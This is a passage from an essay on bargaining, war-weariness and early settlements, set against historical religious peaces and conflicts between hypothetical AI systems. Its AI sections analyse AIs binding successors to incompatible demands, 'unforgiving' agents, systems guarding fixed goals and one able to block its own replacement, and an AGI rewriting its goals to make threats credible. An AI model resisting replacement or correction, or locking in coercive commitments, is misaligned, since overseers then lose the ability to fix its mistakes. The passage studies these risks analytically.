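This gives exhaustion a role unrelated to learning, although it fits the Thirty Years' War only loosely, since the governments that made peace in 1648 could have fought on. Fighting to exhaustion would also be a terrible way to settle a dispute over the long-term future. The prospect of heavy losses may be enough to produce a settlement. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found in an experiment on shifting power that high fighting costs almost eliminated this kind of war, provided the rising side made a large enough offer at the start.

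### Commitments that collide

Being able to make binding promises would solve the problem of shifting power, but it could create another. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Because each needs time to check what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before discovering that they add up to 120 per cent.

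An example with invented payoffs shows why well-informed AIs might take this risk. If both stay flexible, they get 50 each. If only one locks in, the other sees this and accepts 40, leaving 60 for the first. If both lock in, they fight and end up with 20 each. Locking in therefore gains an AI 10 against a flexible rival but loses it 20 against one that has also locked in. The two choices have the same expected payoff when the rival locks in one time in three, and if both AIs lock in at that rate, they fight one time in nine. If a fight left both with nothing, they would still fight one time in 25. Each AI correctly judges the other's strength, resolve and losses from fighting, but doesn't know that the other is locking in at about the same time.

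*A high-level model of AI bargaining* also assumes that neither side has private information. But it doesn't assume that the AIs will reach a balance like the one above, since each may misjudge what the other will commit to. The essay points out that an AI may even have reason to avoid seeing the other's demand. If Bob expects Alice to see his high demand and give way, he has a reason to make it. Alice can remove that reason by refusing to receive his message until she has made her own commitment, but Bob can do the same to her.

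The commitments don't have to be so rigid. An AI could commit to demanding 60 per cent unless the other has made the same demand, in which case it would accept 50. A reader of the essay suggests limiting the punishment instead. Each side would let the other keep no more than 49 per cent, and would destroy another half a point for every point by which its own share fell short of 51. Two parties following this rule would end up with 47 each, which is wasteful but far better than all-out war. The Center on Long-Term Risk's own remedy is a "safe Pareto improvement", a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies were.

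Fighting does not help two sides settle if neither can revoke its demand. A human government can change its mind or its leaders after a defeat, but a successor AI that cannot accept less than 60 per cent would keep demanding that much until one side could no longer fight. If its designers let the commitment lapse after heavy losses, they could also have let it lapse as soon as the conflict between the demands was discovered.

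### When one side cannot hurt the other

Now suppose A would win a war with probability 0.99 and lose only 0.1 units by fighting, while B would lose 10. A will accept no less than 98.9 units. B expects a net loss from war, so it would accept any share. A settlement range still exists, but B can get at most 1.1 units, and A has little to gain by bargaining. A mutually hurting stalemate can't form, because A can break any deadlock by escalating and hardly suffers while it lasts.

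Such power can produce a quick agreement. Alesina and Drazen note that Britain stabilised its finances soon after the First World War because the Conservatives were dominant, and did so in ways that suited Conservative voters. But power can also make agreement less likely. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* argues that stronger states make riskier demands, so their threats fail more often. When they think the target is determined, they ask for less and are more likely to succeed. This prediction comes from a model in which the stronger side is unsure how much the weaker one will put up with, so it wouldn't apply with full information, when A would know exactly what B would accept.

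The harder problem for B is keeping whatever it gets. In Fearon's model of cooperation, the less a state loses without an agreement, the less willing it is to keep to terms that favour the other side. If A would lose almost nothing by breaking the deal, B's share depends on A's continued goodwill. Humans could face this problem with AI systems that no longer need human labour, and so could any state whose rival gained a decisive lead in AI.

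Whether fighting would help B depends on whether A is as safe as it seems. If it isn't, B may be able to fight A to a stalemate, as some African rebels did against government armies. If B can't hurt A, fighting will only confirm this, and B will probably end up with less than A would have given it for surrendering. B could still ask for things that A hardly values, and A might agree, but A could later take them back as easily as it gave them.

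## Whether suffering brings committed believers to terms

A party that loses almost nothing by fighting has little reason to settle, but one that loses a great deal may not settle either if its members treat their losses as a reason to go on. Ripeness theory assumes that parties weigh what they lose against what they gain, and so look for a less painful alternative as a conflict gets worse. Zartman accepts that pain sometimes makes a party more determined instead.

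### Four sources of resistance

The mildest source is ordinary perseverance, since most people who meet opposition try harder before they think of giving up. Zartman's definition of a hurting stalemate allows for such attempts to escape it, but doesn't specify how long they will last.

People under attack also tend to think worse of the attacker, which makes resistance seem more justified and reconciliation harder. Measures meant to ripen a conflict can therefore make it less ripe.

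Zartman, following the writer Eric Hoffer, calls some parties "true believers". They think a just struggle demands sacrifice, so they take more pain as a reason to struggle more. They can relax when the pressure eases or the other side admits it was wrong, because they can then claim their sacrifices were worthwhile.

Finally, whole cultures may honour people for holding out, whatever the result. Zartman's example is Iraq in 1990–91, where he thinks each increase in American pressure raised the level of pain Iraq was prepared to accept. This is the weakest part of his account. He admits that there is no independent way to identify such cultures, so an analyst may apply the label to any country that refuses to give in. He also points out that the United States did not want to negotiate, which could explain the lack of talks on its own.

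The example of A and B shows how committed belief could affect a settlement. B has a 0.4 chance of winning 100 units. If fighting costs B 10 units, B will settle for as little as 30, and if the cost rises to 20, it will settle for 20. Suppose B's members also value sacrifice for its own sake, at 1.5 units for every unit they lose. B's minimum is then 40 − 10 + 15 = 45 at a cost of 10, and 50 at a cost of 20. A still loses 10 units by fighting and wants at least 50 for itself, so the higher cost to B shrinks the settlement range from five units to a single point, and any more pressure on B will eliminate it. If B's members valued sacrifice at only half a unit for every unit lost, pressure would still lower B's demands, but half as fast.

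### The Iran hostage negotiations

In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran held 52 Americans until January 1981. The usual explanation for the delay is that Iran's leaders had more to gain by keeping the hostages than by releasing them, at least until the parliamentary election of 1980.

Zartman also presents a later interpretation by Russell Moses, in which Iran's leaders wanted the United States to show contrition and saw pressure as the opposite. American officials expected pressure to bring Iran to the table, but on Moses's reading it delayed talks because the Iranians took it as proof that the Americans had learned nothing.

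The case doesn't settle which explanation is right. Zartman himself suspects that the hostages were freed more because their value had fallen than because of any difference in approach. Iran's earlier demand for an American apology also turned out to be negotiable. The four conditions for release that Ayatollah Khomeini named in September 1980 did not include it. Iraq invaded ten days later, which gave Iran another reason to want its frozen money back.

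An admission of guilt can sometimes work, and the side making it may give up little. In 1968 North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo*. It released the crew after an American general signed a confession he had just disowned aloud. Zartman notes that people usually cite the incident as an aberration, and he hesitates to recommend contrition as a general method.

His main reply is that ripe moments are harder to find with true believers, so negotiations take longer, but that eventually the believers or their followers "must eat too". This is a reasonable claim about people, but it sets no time limit, so no amount of continued fighting could disprove it. Leaders also seldom go hungry, and if the suffering falls on their followers alone, it will bring peace only if the followers can desert, persuade or replace them.

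### Religious demands and negotiated endings

Wars over religious demands offer a rough test of whether strong convictions prevent settlement. In *Fighting with Faith*, Svensson (2007) examined every government-rebel pair from 1989 to 2003 in the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a database of armed conflicts. He recorded whether either side had made explicit religious demands and, separately, whether the two sides came from different religious traditions. Pairs with religious demands were less likely to reach a negotiated settlement, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, though not necessarily large. A difference of religion by itself had no effect.

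Svensson argues that people who base a demand on religious tradition come to see the issue as indivisible. Such a group could suffer badly and want the war to end, yet still see no acceptable way to divide what it is fighting for.

Svensson and his colleague Desirée Nilsson later built a larger data set. Nilsson and Svensson (2018) report in *What We Know* that 3 per cent of the pairs at war in 1975 were fighting over a religious claim, compared with 55 per cent in 2015. They thought it was still unclear whether such claims could be negotiated. *Resolving Jihadists Conflicts?*, the final report on a project that Svensson began in 2015, draws on data up to 2021. It finds that civil wars involving Islamist demands are less likely to end than others and more likely to restart. But it finds that "cosmic wars", in which the parties fight over whole world views, end under the same conditions as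 other wars. The report attributes much of the difficulty to the rebels' ties to networks such as al-Qaeda and to governments listing the rebels as terrorists.

Nilsson and Svensson (2026), in *Jihadist Peace*, add that an appeal to a transnational cause makes it harder to judge the warring parties' strength and resolve. A government fighting a local group can't easily tell how much help the group might get from abroad. If this is right, part of what looks like fanaticism is the same problem of private information that prolongs other wars.

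Other researchers doubt that religion affects how wars end. In *Is Religion a Barrier to Peace?*, Deitch (2022) studied 118 domestic conflicts between 1990 and 2014. The religious ones lasted longer, but religion had no strong, significant effect on how they ended or whether they resumed. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a war still under way when a study ends counts as unsettled. If religious wars last longer, fewer of them will have reached a settlement by any given date.

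Governments may also refuse to talk. *In Good Faith?* (Klocek 2015) argues that officials often assume religious rebels are irrational and so don't negotiate seriously. For instance, after the Philippine government signed an agreement with Muslim rebels at Tripoli in 1976, President Marcos undermined it by setting up his own regional government and choosing its leaders. Klocek accepts that such examples don't prove a general bias. *Negotiating Peace with Islamists?*, a 2024 review of 57 studies, finds that researchers blame rebels for their ideology and scattered organisation, and governments for overlooking grievances they could have negotiated.

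Lindgren and Sonnenschein (2021), in *Bloody, Intense, and Durable*, argue that researchers have no convincing way to separate religious conflicts from secular ones. They object that one of Svensson's definitions of religion is broad enough to include neoliberalism. This objection weakens general claims about "religion" more than it weakens Svensson's 2007 result, which concerns demands the parties stated openly. But stated demands may not reflect real motives, and Nilsson and Svensson themselves warn in *Mapping armed conflicts over Islamist claims* that economic interests or a desire for power may lie behind religious arguments.

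Religious demands probably make wars longer and harder to settle. But the studies do not show that suffering fails to make believers more willing to settle, because none of them compares how believers and others respond to the same losses.

### How a long war might change a believing party

Members of a violent religious group may change their values. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Strategic Monitor 2015* suggests, partly from research on non-religious terrorist groups, that younger members may care less about the cause than the founders did. It also observes that large-scale religious conflict has disappeared from most of Europe as religious institutions have lost influence and people have grown richer. But those changes came long after the main wars of religion, and the parties made peace in 1648 without giving up their doctrines.

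Svensson's project found that wars over world views tend to end when mobilisation loses momentum among the general population. The finding is weak evidence for a change of values, because people could have stopped believing or could equally still believe but no longer want to risk their sons.

**Believers may keep their values and change their means.** The evidence for this is better. *How Holy Wars End* (Svensson and Harding 2011) examined armed conflicts in Asia in which a party had made explicit religious demands. None of the parties making these demands gave them up, but in about half of the cases the two sides reached some accommodation that did not require them to.

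Often a religious group gives up some of its secular claims instead. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel group in the southern Philippines, once fought for an independent state. In 2014 it accepted an autonomous region within the country, where Islamic law would apply to Muslims in some matters. It could make this bargain without deciding that Islam mattered less. Svensson's project also counts fourteen Islamist armed groups that formed political parties as they moved towards peaceful politics.

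A party's change of methods may not last if the other side closes off the peaceful alternative. In Tajikistan, the Islamic Renaissance Party made peace in 1997 in return for a place in politics, and the government banned it in 2015. A party also may not need to suffer before it changes its methods. Svensson's project suggests that East Asia may have had fewer Islamist conflicts than other regions because Islamists there could pursue their aims through legal politics.

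**Different people may take charge.** In his study of Rhodesia, Stedman found that a new leader may see a hurting stalemate that the previous one missed, even in the same military situation. A leader who has promised victory for years has a lot to lose by admitting deadlock, while a successor can blame the failure on someone else. Stedman also found that leaders may fear domestic rivals more than the enemy, so the catastrophe that pushes them towards talks can be losing their own position.

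South Africa is a plausible example of a change of leader helping to bring about a settlement. F. W. de Klerk replaced P. W. Botha as president in 1989 and by the following February had legalised the African National Congress and released Nelson Mandela. But Botha's government had already held secret talks with Mandela, and the Cold War was ending, so the change of leader was only one of several causes.

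Outsiders can't easily choose the new leaders. British officials in Cyprus deported Archbishop Makarios, the leading Greek Cypriot politician, in 1956. Klocek describes a promise, broadcast by radio, that his absence would let moderates come forward. The insurgency continued, and Makarios became the first president of independent Cyprus in 1960. War can also kill or discredit moderates. Stedman found that new leaders can see a stalemate their predecessors did not, but not that they usually will.

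A war may speed up a change of leaders by discrediting those who started it, but elections, illness and retirement also bring new people to power. If the main obstacle is one leader's refusal to admit a deadlock, more suffering among the population is a slow and uncertain way to remove it.

### AI systems with fixed goals

Many writers on AI safety expect advanced AI systems to protect their goals from change, because a system whose goals were changed would do less to achieve its original ones. Such a system might not tire, grieve or grow old, in which case war-weariness would not bring it to terms. But it would also have no need to justify past losses or prove its courage, unless its training had given it something like those human tendencies. A system that only compared its prospects could accept a deadlock sooner than a human true believer would.

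Whether suffering brings a system to terms depends largely on what the system counts as a cost. Clifton and colleagues distinguish conflict that is costly by human standards from conflict that is costly by the AIs' own. Suppose A and B are now AI systems, and a war between them would kill millions of people but cost each system only 1 unit of resources. The settlement range would be only 2 units wide, so slight overconfidence could rule out a deal.

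Some preferences would make matters worse. Clifton and colleagues describe an "unforgiving" agent, which would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. Two such agents with different preferred settlements would behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither had chosen to. They would resemble true believers with no physical needs to push them towards a settlement. Clifton and colleagues consider this extreme unlikely, but think milder versions could arise in training. For example, if developers select the systems that do best relative to others, a system may gain by harming its rivals even when it also harms itself. Systems that learn from human behaviour may also copy biases towards conflict that people would reject on reflection.

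Resources are useful for most goals, though, and a system whose goal is to build or compute something loses by destroying energy, chips or factories. This is the closest equivalent to Zartman's point about food. The system has a reason to avoid war because it expects these losses, so it doesn't have to experience them first.

Only some of the ways war can change a human party apply fully to an AI system. A system with fixed goals can still change its methods, and could do so as soon as it predicted that fighting would not serve those goals. A change of leadership is possible only while someone can replace or retrain the system. A new model with the same goals might recognise a deadlock that the old one had misjudged, but a system able to prevent its own replacement could keep acting on its mistake.

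Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an artificial general intelligence might change its own goals to bargain better, provided other agents could observe at least part of those goals. It could then make its promises more believable by coming to value keeping them, without going through a war. But it could also change its goals to make its threats more believable or to resist the threats of others, which might leave two such systems further from agreement.

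## Religious and political settlements reached before a war

The evidence on ripeness, exhaustion and learning comes mostly from disputes that had already turned violent. Textbooks record the treaties that end wars, but when two communities settle a quarrel early, the agreement may leave only a few lines in a council's minutes, and few people write about wars that were avoided.

### Counting the wars that did not happen

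In a hypothetical group of 1,000 pairs of neighboring rival communities, 100 pairs go to war, and 60 of those wars end in a treaty. The other 900 pairs agree on terms without fighting. A historian who collects famous peace treaties will find the 60 settlements that followed a war and miss the 900 that did not.

Counting every peaceful pair as a settlement would be the opposite mistake. If 880 of the peaceful pairs had no serious dispute, only 20 reached a real settlement without fighting, and 60 of the 80 settlements followed a war. To test the frequency claim, a researcher would have to count serious disputes as well as years of peace.

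Fearon and David Laitin's *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996) is a well-known attempt at part of this count. They estimated that neighbouring ethnic groups in sub-Saharan Africa had some 38,000 opportunities to fight from 1960 to 1979, counting each pair once a year, and found 20 recorded incidents. That is about five a year for every 10,000 pairs. At that rate, about one pair in forty would fight at least once in fifty years.

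Records from that period probably miss many small clashes, but violence would still be rare even if the true rate were ten times higher. The figures are weaker evidence about settlements, because many of the peaceful neighbours may have had no conflict of values, or one group may have dominated the other.

Fearon and Laitin describe two ways neighbouring groups might keep the peace. People may be careful because they expect any quarrel between individuals to set off indiscriminate revenge between the groups. Alternatively, each group may punish its own troublemakers, and its neighbours let it do so because they would find it harder to identify the culprit. The fear of revenge relies on a threat of war on a small scale. Leaving each group to police its own members is closer to a settlement, because both groups accept a rule about how to handle offences, even if it is unwritten.

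A few historical cases can't show how common early settlements are, but they can test the claim that rivals must fight before they can settle. The cases need to include failures, because a list of successes would be as misleading as a list of peace treaties, which leaves out disputes settled without a war.

### The Warsaw Confederation of 1573

In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a large class of nobles shared power with the king. When Sigismund II Augustus died in July 1572 without an heir, the nobles had to choose his successor but had not agreed how. The country's Christians included Catholics, Orthodox, Lutherans, Calvinists and the Polish Brethren, who rejected the doctrine of the Trinity.

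Wasiak (2022), in *Fight for Religious Tolerance during the First Polish Interregnum (1572-1573)*, uses three early chronicles to describe how people feared foreign invasion and disorder at home. They borrowed money to buy weapons, which became scarce and expensive. Non-Catholics also worried that a zealous Catholic king would attack their religious freedom and set off a civil war.

The St Bartholomew's Day massacre took place in France in August 1572. Henry of Valois, the French king's brother, was one of the strongest candidates for the Polish throne. Müller (2023), in *Unfriede in Europa, Friede in Polen-Litauen*, calls him a key figure in the events in Paris, though not a direct participant in the plot.

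Five months after the massacre, the nobles and bishops met in Warsaw to arrange the election. Łopatecki (2023), in *Konfederacja generalna warszawska*, reconstructs how they agreed on a religious peace. Three supporters of the Reformation wanted one modelled on the Peace of Augsburg. On 22 January the assembly appointed a commission under a Catholic bishop, Stanisław Karnkowski. Five of the commission's eight senators belonged to the Catholic party. The commission had a text after five days, but the other bishops objected that it would permit every kind of blasphemy and take away the clergy's privileges.

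Karnkowski slipped out of Warsaw on the morning of 28 January. Primate Jakub Uchański, the head of the Polish church, took over the commission, which made many changes. The assembly accepted the new version that day, but it was too late in the evening to sign a clean copy. By the next day the secretary of the pope's envoy had been lobbying Uchański, who refused to sign and protested against the text.

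The nobles promised, for themselves and their descendants, to keep the peace despite their religious differences. In the translation given by Free Speech History's *1573*, they "will not for a different faith or a change of churches shed blood". They also promised not to punish one another for religion with confiscation, imprisonment or banishment, and to resist together anyone who tried to shed blood over it, even if he had official orders. Their stated reason was that religious disagreement could easily lead to the kind of harmful unrest they could see in other kingdoms.

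Only one bishop, Franciszek Krasiński of Kraków, signed the Warsaw Confederation in January 1573. *Nietolerancyjna konfederacja warszawska* (Ptaszyński, 2024) describes the defence Krasiński sent to his angry cathedral clergy. He wrote that Catholic as well as Protestant nobles had pressed him to sign, and that the Church might lose its legal protection if he refused. He also argued that the agreement would not harm Catholics under a Catholic king and that they might need it under a Protestant one. Both sides had reason to want safeguards while the throne was vacant, because neither knew whether the next king would be Catholic or Protestant.

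The nobles elected Henry in May 1573 and sent a delegation to France, where he swore at Notre Dame in September to uphold the agreement (Polish History). Catholic opponents tried again at his coronation in Kraków the following February. *Impietas Gravissima* (Gregorowicz, 2023) describes how papal diplomats and some bishops planned to use an older oath that left out the religious peace. Jan Firlej, a leading Calvinist, noticed the omission during the ceremony and threatened that the nobles would not recognise the coronation. Henry added a promise to keep the peace, and Karnkowski got him to add another protecting the Church's rights.

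### Why nobles of both faiths agreed

The pope's envoy, Cardinal Commendone, reported with concern that most Catholic nobles supported the Confederation more or less openly. One reason was that a king who could confiscate a Protestant's estate for heresy might later find a pretext to take a Catholic's. Rzeczycki, in an essay for the website Polish History, adds that nobles made up about 8 per cent of the population, compared with 2 per cent in France. Since 1505 the king had needed the consent of their deputies to make new law, and a parliament of mixed faiths would not give him the power to persecute.

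The Confederation also confirmed much that was already normal. Catholics and Orthodox Christians had lived under the same rulers since the fourteenth century. According to Müller, parliament suspended the bishops' power to try heretics in 1552 and confirmed in 1556–57 that nobles could choose their own chaplains, and in 1557 the king allowed the largely Protestant city of Danzig to celebrate communion in the Protestant way. These measures were to last only until a church council could settle the religious dispute. In 1573 the nobles dropped that condition and promised peace for ever.

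Ptaszyński disputes the view, common among historians, that the Confederation was a milestone of toleration. It promised freedom from persecution, which in his view largely repeated what parliament had agreed under the late king, but it didn't legalise any Protestant church, define religious freedom or guarantee everyone's freedom of conscience. He groups it with the religious peaces of Kappel, Augsburg, Nantes and Westphalia, and thinks its main purpose was to protect the state from a revolt by religious radicals. Many Protestant leaders had wanted a Protestant state church, so they too settled for less than they had hoped.

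Müller agrees that the nobles did not proclaim religious freedom as a principle, but still considers their solution exceptional for its time. Unlike the Peace of Augsburg, the Warsaw text did not specify which Christian doctrines were acceptable. The two historians differ mainly over how much credit to give the nobles. If Ptaszyński is right, the case is just as useful as an example of early settlement, because a settlement requires only terms on which rivals can live together. His account also helps explain how Catholics could accept those terms.

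Under the Confederation's terms, landowners could still press their own faith on the peasants, and townspeople's rights depended on the status of their town. Augustyniak (2013), in *Non de Fide, Sed de Securitate Pacis*, notes that people at the time saw the Confederation as a guarantee of the nobles' privileges. The settlement was among the nobles, who made up perhaps a twelfth of the population.

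### How long the Polish peace held

The agreement was not followed by a civil war between Catholics and Protestants like the one in France. Every later king had to swear to keep the religious peace. Ptaszyński describes the agreement as the basis for coexistence over the next two centuries, although it protected Protestants less and less well.

In 1577 King Stephen Báthory let the city of Warsaw punish heretics who threatened public order "under the pretext of religion", a phrase from the Confederation itself. Ten years later Protestants asked parliament to recognise their clergy's authority and let them build churches freely, but the bishops refused to support them. In Lublin, where the kingdom's main appeal court sat, rioters attacked Protestants in 1611, 1614, 1620 and 1627. After the 1627 riot the court fined two Protestant senators for provoking it, partly because they had defended their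 houses. King Sigismund III banned all Protestant services in the city in 1630.

Kempa (2023), in *Konfederacja warszawska w trzech bezkrólewiach*, describes how Catholic nobles, many of whom were still proud of the Confederation in 1587, had come to see it as a necessary evil by 1648. By then, no Catholic deputy or senator spoke up for Protestant demands in parliament. The law had barely changed, but courts run by nobles had become the Protestants' worst problem. In 1658 parliament ordered the Polish Brethren to convert or leave the country. The Commonwealth did not entirely escape religious violence either, since the Cossack uprising of 1648 drew partly on Orthodox grievances.

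The agreement therefore kept Catholic and Protestant nobles from fighting each other, but secured something like equal treatment for only two or three generations. It may have lasted partly because Protestants became too few to fight. Müller observes that they lost ground to the Catholic Church almost everywhere without a violent campaign against them. Protestants who cared mainly about survival fared far better than those in France, but those who hoped to convert the country were slowly defeated.

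### The Edict of Torda

Transylvania, a principality between the Habsburg lands and the Ottoman Empire, had made a similar choice five years earlier. In January 1568 its assembly met at Torda and decided that preachers could explain the Gospel as they understood it. Congregations could keep a preacher they liked and refuse one they disliked. The assembly forbade anyone to threaten a preacher with prison or dismissal for his teaching, because faith was "the gift of God". The principality came to recognise the Catholic, Lutheran, Calvinist and Unitarian churches. Müller notes that Stephen Báthory, a Catholic and the future king of Poland, had to swear to protect all four when he became Transylvania's ruler in 1571.

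The assembly had removed one common cause of conflict in 1556, when it took over the estates of the Catholic bishopric. In Germany, Catholics and Protestants kept quarrelling over church lands until 1648. The freedom granted at Torda had limits. The Orthodox Church, to which most Romanians belonged, did not get the same standing. In the 1570s the authorities banned further religious innovation, and the Unitarian leader Ferenc Dávid died in 1579 while imprisoned for breaking the ban.

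Transylvania had not had a war between its churches, but rival claimants had fought over the Hungarian crown since 1526, with Habsburg and Ottoman armies on opposite sides. Transylvania's leaders knew that division would encourage one empire or the other to intervene.

### The Dutch Pacification of 1917

For decades Dutch Calvinists and Catholics demanded public money for their own schools, while many liberals defended a single system of religiously neutral state schools. After an 1878 law made religious schools more expensive to run, hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions against it. Liberals and socialists wanted to extend the vote, which many religious politicians resisted.

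In 1913 a liberal Dutch prime minister, Pieter Cort van der Linden, asked the leaders of all the main parties to work out a solution for the schools. In the resulting exchange, known as the Pacification, the religious parties got equal funding for their schools, under a rule still in force, and the left got the vote for all men. A switch to proportional representation assured each group that it would keep its share of seats. Changing the constitution required an election between two votes in parliament, so the parties agreed not to challenge one another's sitting members.

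This settlement is the clearest real example so far of Zartman's mutually enticing opportunity. Each side gave way on the issue it cared about less, as in Tomasik's bargain between ecologists and animal welfarists, and neither had to decide what children should believe.

In *The Politics of Accommodation* (1968), the political scientist Arend Lijphart asked why the Netherlands was so stable when it was so divided. Dutch Catholics, Calvinists, socialists and liberals had their own schools, newspapers, unions and clubs, and seldom mixed. Many theories of the time implied that a democracy split in this way would become unstable. Lijphart argued that the leaders of these groups saw the danger and cooperated to prevent it. He called this a self-negating prediction, meaning a forecast of breakdown that turns out false because people believe it and act on it.

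The idea adds to the selection problem, because when leaders foresee a conflict and prevent it, later observers may conclude that there was never any danger. Observers can just as easily make the opposite error and describe a quiet country as one that narrowly avoided disaster. Supporting Lijphart's theory therefore requires evidence that the leaders feared conflict at the time. Dutch leaders had reason to value unity in 1917, since the Netherlands was neutral in a world war that had reached its borders. There is much less reason to think that Dutch Calvinists and liberals were close to violence over school funding.

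### South Africa from 1990 to 1994

The danger in South Africa was much easier to see. The white minority government had the strongest army in the region but could not restore order in the black townships for long. The African National Congress (ANC) could make the country very hard to govern but had no prospect of defeating the army. Both sides feared a catastrophe, and Zartman thinks this fear led them to negotiate. They did so without a mediator.

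Formal talks in South Africa began in December 1991, and nearly 69 per cent of white voters backed them in a referendum the following March. The ANC broke off the talks in June 1992 after attackers killed more than 40 residents of the township of Boipatong. It returned only after secret contacts between the chief negotiators and a new agreement in September. That year the communist leader Joe Slovo proposed temporary power-sharing and job guarantees for white officials, which gave the people who ran the army and civil service less to fear from majority rule. Some politicians and business leaders took part in the Mont Fleur exercise, which described four possible futures for the country.

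When a white extremist murdered Chris Hani, a popular ANC and communist leader, in April 1993, many people expected mass violence across South Africa. Instead, the negotiating parties used the crisis to set an election date. Nelson Mandela became president in May 1994, in a government that included his former opponents.

About 14,000 people died in political violence during South Africa's talks between 1990 and 1994, more than in the years just before them. The ANC had begun its armed struggle in 1961, and strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions had done the government great economic harm. South Africa therefore shows that rivals can stop well short of the war they fear, but not that they can settle without having fought at all.

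### Two early settlements that failed

In the 1520s the Swiss Confederation, an alliance of thirteen largely independent cantons, split over the Reformation. Zurich, led by the reformer Huldrych Zwingli, wanted to spread Protestant preaching. Five Catholic cantons resisted and allied with Austria. After one of them burned a Protestant preacher, Zurich declared war in June 1529, and the armies faced each other near the village of Kappel.

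Mediators persuaded Protestant Zurich and the Catholic Swiss cantons to make peace before they fought a battle. The Catholics gave up their Austrian alliance, and parishes in the territories that the cantons ruled jointly could choose their faith by majority vote. But Zwingli believed the terms also required the Catholic cantons to allow Protestant preaching on their own land, which they denied. In 1531 Zurich and its allies cut off the Catholics' supplies of grain and salt to force them to comply. The Catholics attacked in October and killed about 500 of Zurich's men, including Zwingli. The peace that followed let each canton keep its own faith and favoured Catholics in the shared territories. The cantons did not fight another religious war until 1656.

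The Zurich case is some of the best evidence that fighting can help rivals settle. In 1529 Zurich expected to get its way, and the Catholics had not shown that they could stop it. One short campaign corrected Zurich's expectations, as Slantchev's theory of convergence would predict. But the war also produced clearer terms, which alone might explain why the second peace lasted longer than the first.

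In January 1562, France tried to reach a religious settlement before civil war broke out. Catherine de' Medici, who governed for her young son Charles IX, and her chancellor, Michel de L'Hôpital, issued an edict that let Protestants worship outside town walls by day and hold private services inside them. In return, Protestants had to give back the churches they had seized. Catholic judges in Paris refused for weeks to register the edict. On 1 March the Duke of Guise, a powerful Catholic nobleman, came across Protestants worshipping in a barn in the town of Vassy, and his men killed about fifty of them. The Protestant Prince of Condé seized Orléans a month later, and the first of eight civil wars began.

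The edict had much in common with the Edict of Nantes of 1598. As in Germany, people knew roughly what the terms could be long before leaders would accept them. The fighting needed to change the leaders' minds ranged from a few weeks in Switzerland to 36 years in France.

### What kind of conflict came first

The cases look quite different once each kind of earlier conflict has its own column.

| Case | War between the parties | Other people's wars | Threatened war | Non-violent conflict | Outcome |
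|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss peace, 1529 | No battle, but armies in the field | Limited experience of religious war | Immediate | Disputes over preaching | War in 1531 |
| French edict, 1562 | A failed plot and local violence | German religious wars | Serious | Disputes over worship | War within three months |
| Torda, 1568 | None between the churches | German and French religious wars | Mainly foreign intervention | Public religious debates | Lasted, with new limits |
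| Warsaw, 1573 | None between the churches | France above all | Feared during the vacancy | Long disputes in parliament | No Catholic–Protestant civil war, but rights eroded |
| Dutch Pacification, 1917 | None | The First World War, over other issues | Little sign of one | Petitions and elections | Still in force |
| South Africa, 1990–94 | Armed struggle and political killings | Wars in neighbouring countries | Serious | Strikes, boycotts and sanctions | No return to war |

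The Warsaw Confederation, the Edict of Torda and the Dutch Pacification are counterexamples to the strongest form of the claim, that rival value systems never settle without fighting first. A defender could reply that these disputes were never serious enough to cause a war. That is plausible for the Dutch dispute over schools, but harder to believe of Catholics and Protestants in the 1570s, when people with the same beliefs were killing each other in France.

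### Learning from other people's wars

A better objection is that the successful cases learned from wars elsewhere. The Warsaw text refers to other kingdoms, and Rzeczycki writes that Sigismund Augustus had rejected Commendone's advice to suppress heresy because he expected suppressing it would lead to a civil war like those abroad. On this view, somebody had to fight before anyone could settle, and the Poles could settle without a war of their own because the French had already fought.

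The example of religious wars abroad probably explains the timing of the Confederation. It explains less of the content, because the Polish parliament suspended the bishops' heresy trials ten years before France's first religious war. Germany had already fought a religious war by then, so foreign examples may still have played some part.

In France, L'Hôpital and Catherine also had the example of Germany's religious wars and the Peace of Augsburg. They tried to act on it, but their edict failed. A foreign war can therefore help leaders see the danger without making their rivals accept a compromise.

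People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same war. Commendone told the Polish nobles that different confessions could not live peacefully in one kingdom, and that a religious peace might itself cause new conflicts. Ptaszyński finds that French agents in Poland had some success in presenting the massacre as a response to a Protestant conspiracy. A noble who believed them might still support the Confederation, but because he feared rebels rather than persecuting kings. The nobles did not need to agree on what had happened in Paris, as long as they all wanted to prevent similar violence in Poland.

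People can learn more from a foreign war about the harm fighting does than about their own side's strength. A Polish Catholic could learn from news from Paris how terrible a religious war would be, but not whether Catholics would win one in Poland. In the example of A and B, such news would make both expect more harm from fighting and so widen the settlement range, without bringing their estimates of victory any closer. That may be enough for a settlement when the estimates aren't too far apart. In 1529, Zurich may have been too confident for a foreign example to be enough.

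If rivals can learn from other people's wars even some of the time, the claim that they must fight before settling is much weaker. Many rivals could then learn from a single war without each having to fight their own.

### What the successes had in common

The lasting agreements included the people who could have started a war. Polish nobles had weapons and retainers, and they swore to the peace themselves. In South Africa, the government and the ANC could each speak for most of their armed supporters, and they spent months winning over smaller parties that threatened to stay out. The French crown, by contrast, announced terms that Guise and his allies had not accepted and that it could not enforce. This pattern fits te Brake's view that lasting religious peaces had the grudging consent of those who controlled the armies and the money.

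Expectations about the future also mattered. French Protestants were gaining converts quickly in 1562, and many hoped to win over the young king. Catholics could reasonably fear that a limited right to worship would soon expand. Zurich also expected its faith to keep spreading. Powell expects bargains to fail in these conditions because the side losing ground has a reason to act early. By contrast, the Polish nobles were confirming existing practice, and the Dutch parties adopted a voting system that protected them against large shifts in power.

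The lasting agreements also gave each side something it wanted besides peace. Polish nobles shared an interest in limiting royal power, and the Dutch parties traded school funding for wider voting rights. By contrast, the Swiss and French Protestants wanted more freedom to preach, which their opponents wanted to deny them.

A weak central government can't fully explain Poland's success, because the Holy Roman Empire and the Swiss Confederation also had weak central governments and both went to war. In those two places, the rival faiths controlled separate territories, each with its own soldiers and treasury. Polish Catholics and Protestants owned neighbouring estates, sat in the same local assemblies and often belonged to the same families. A religious war would have required many of them to fight people whose help they needed against the king.

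## Forecasting the outcome instead of fighting

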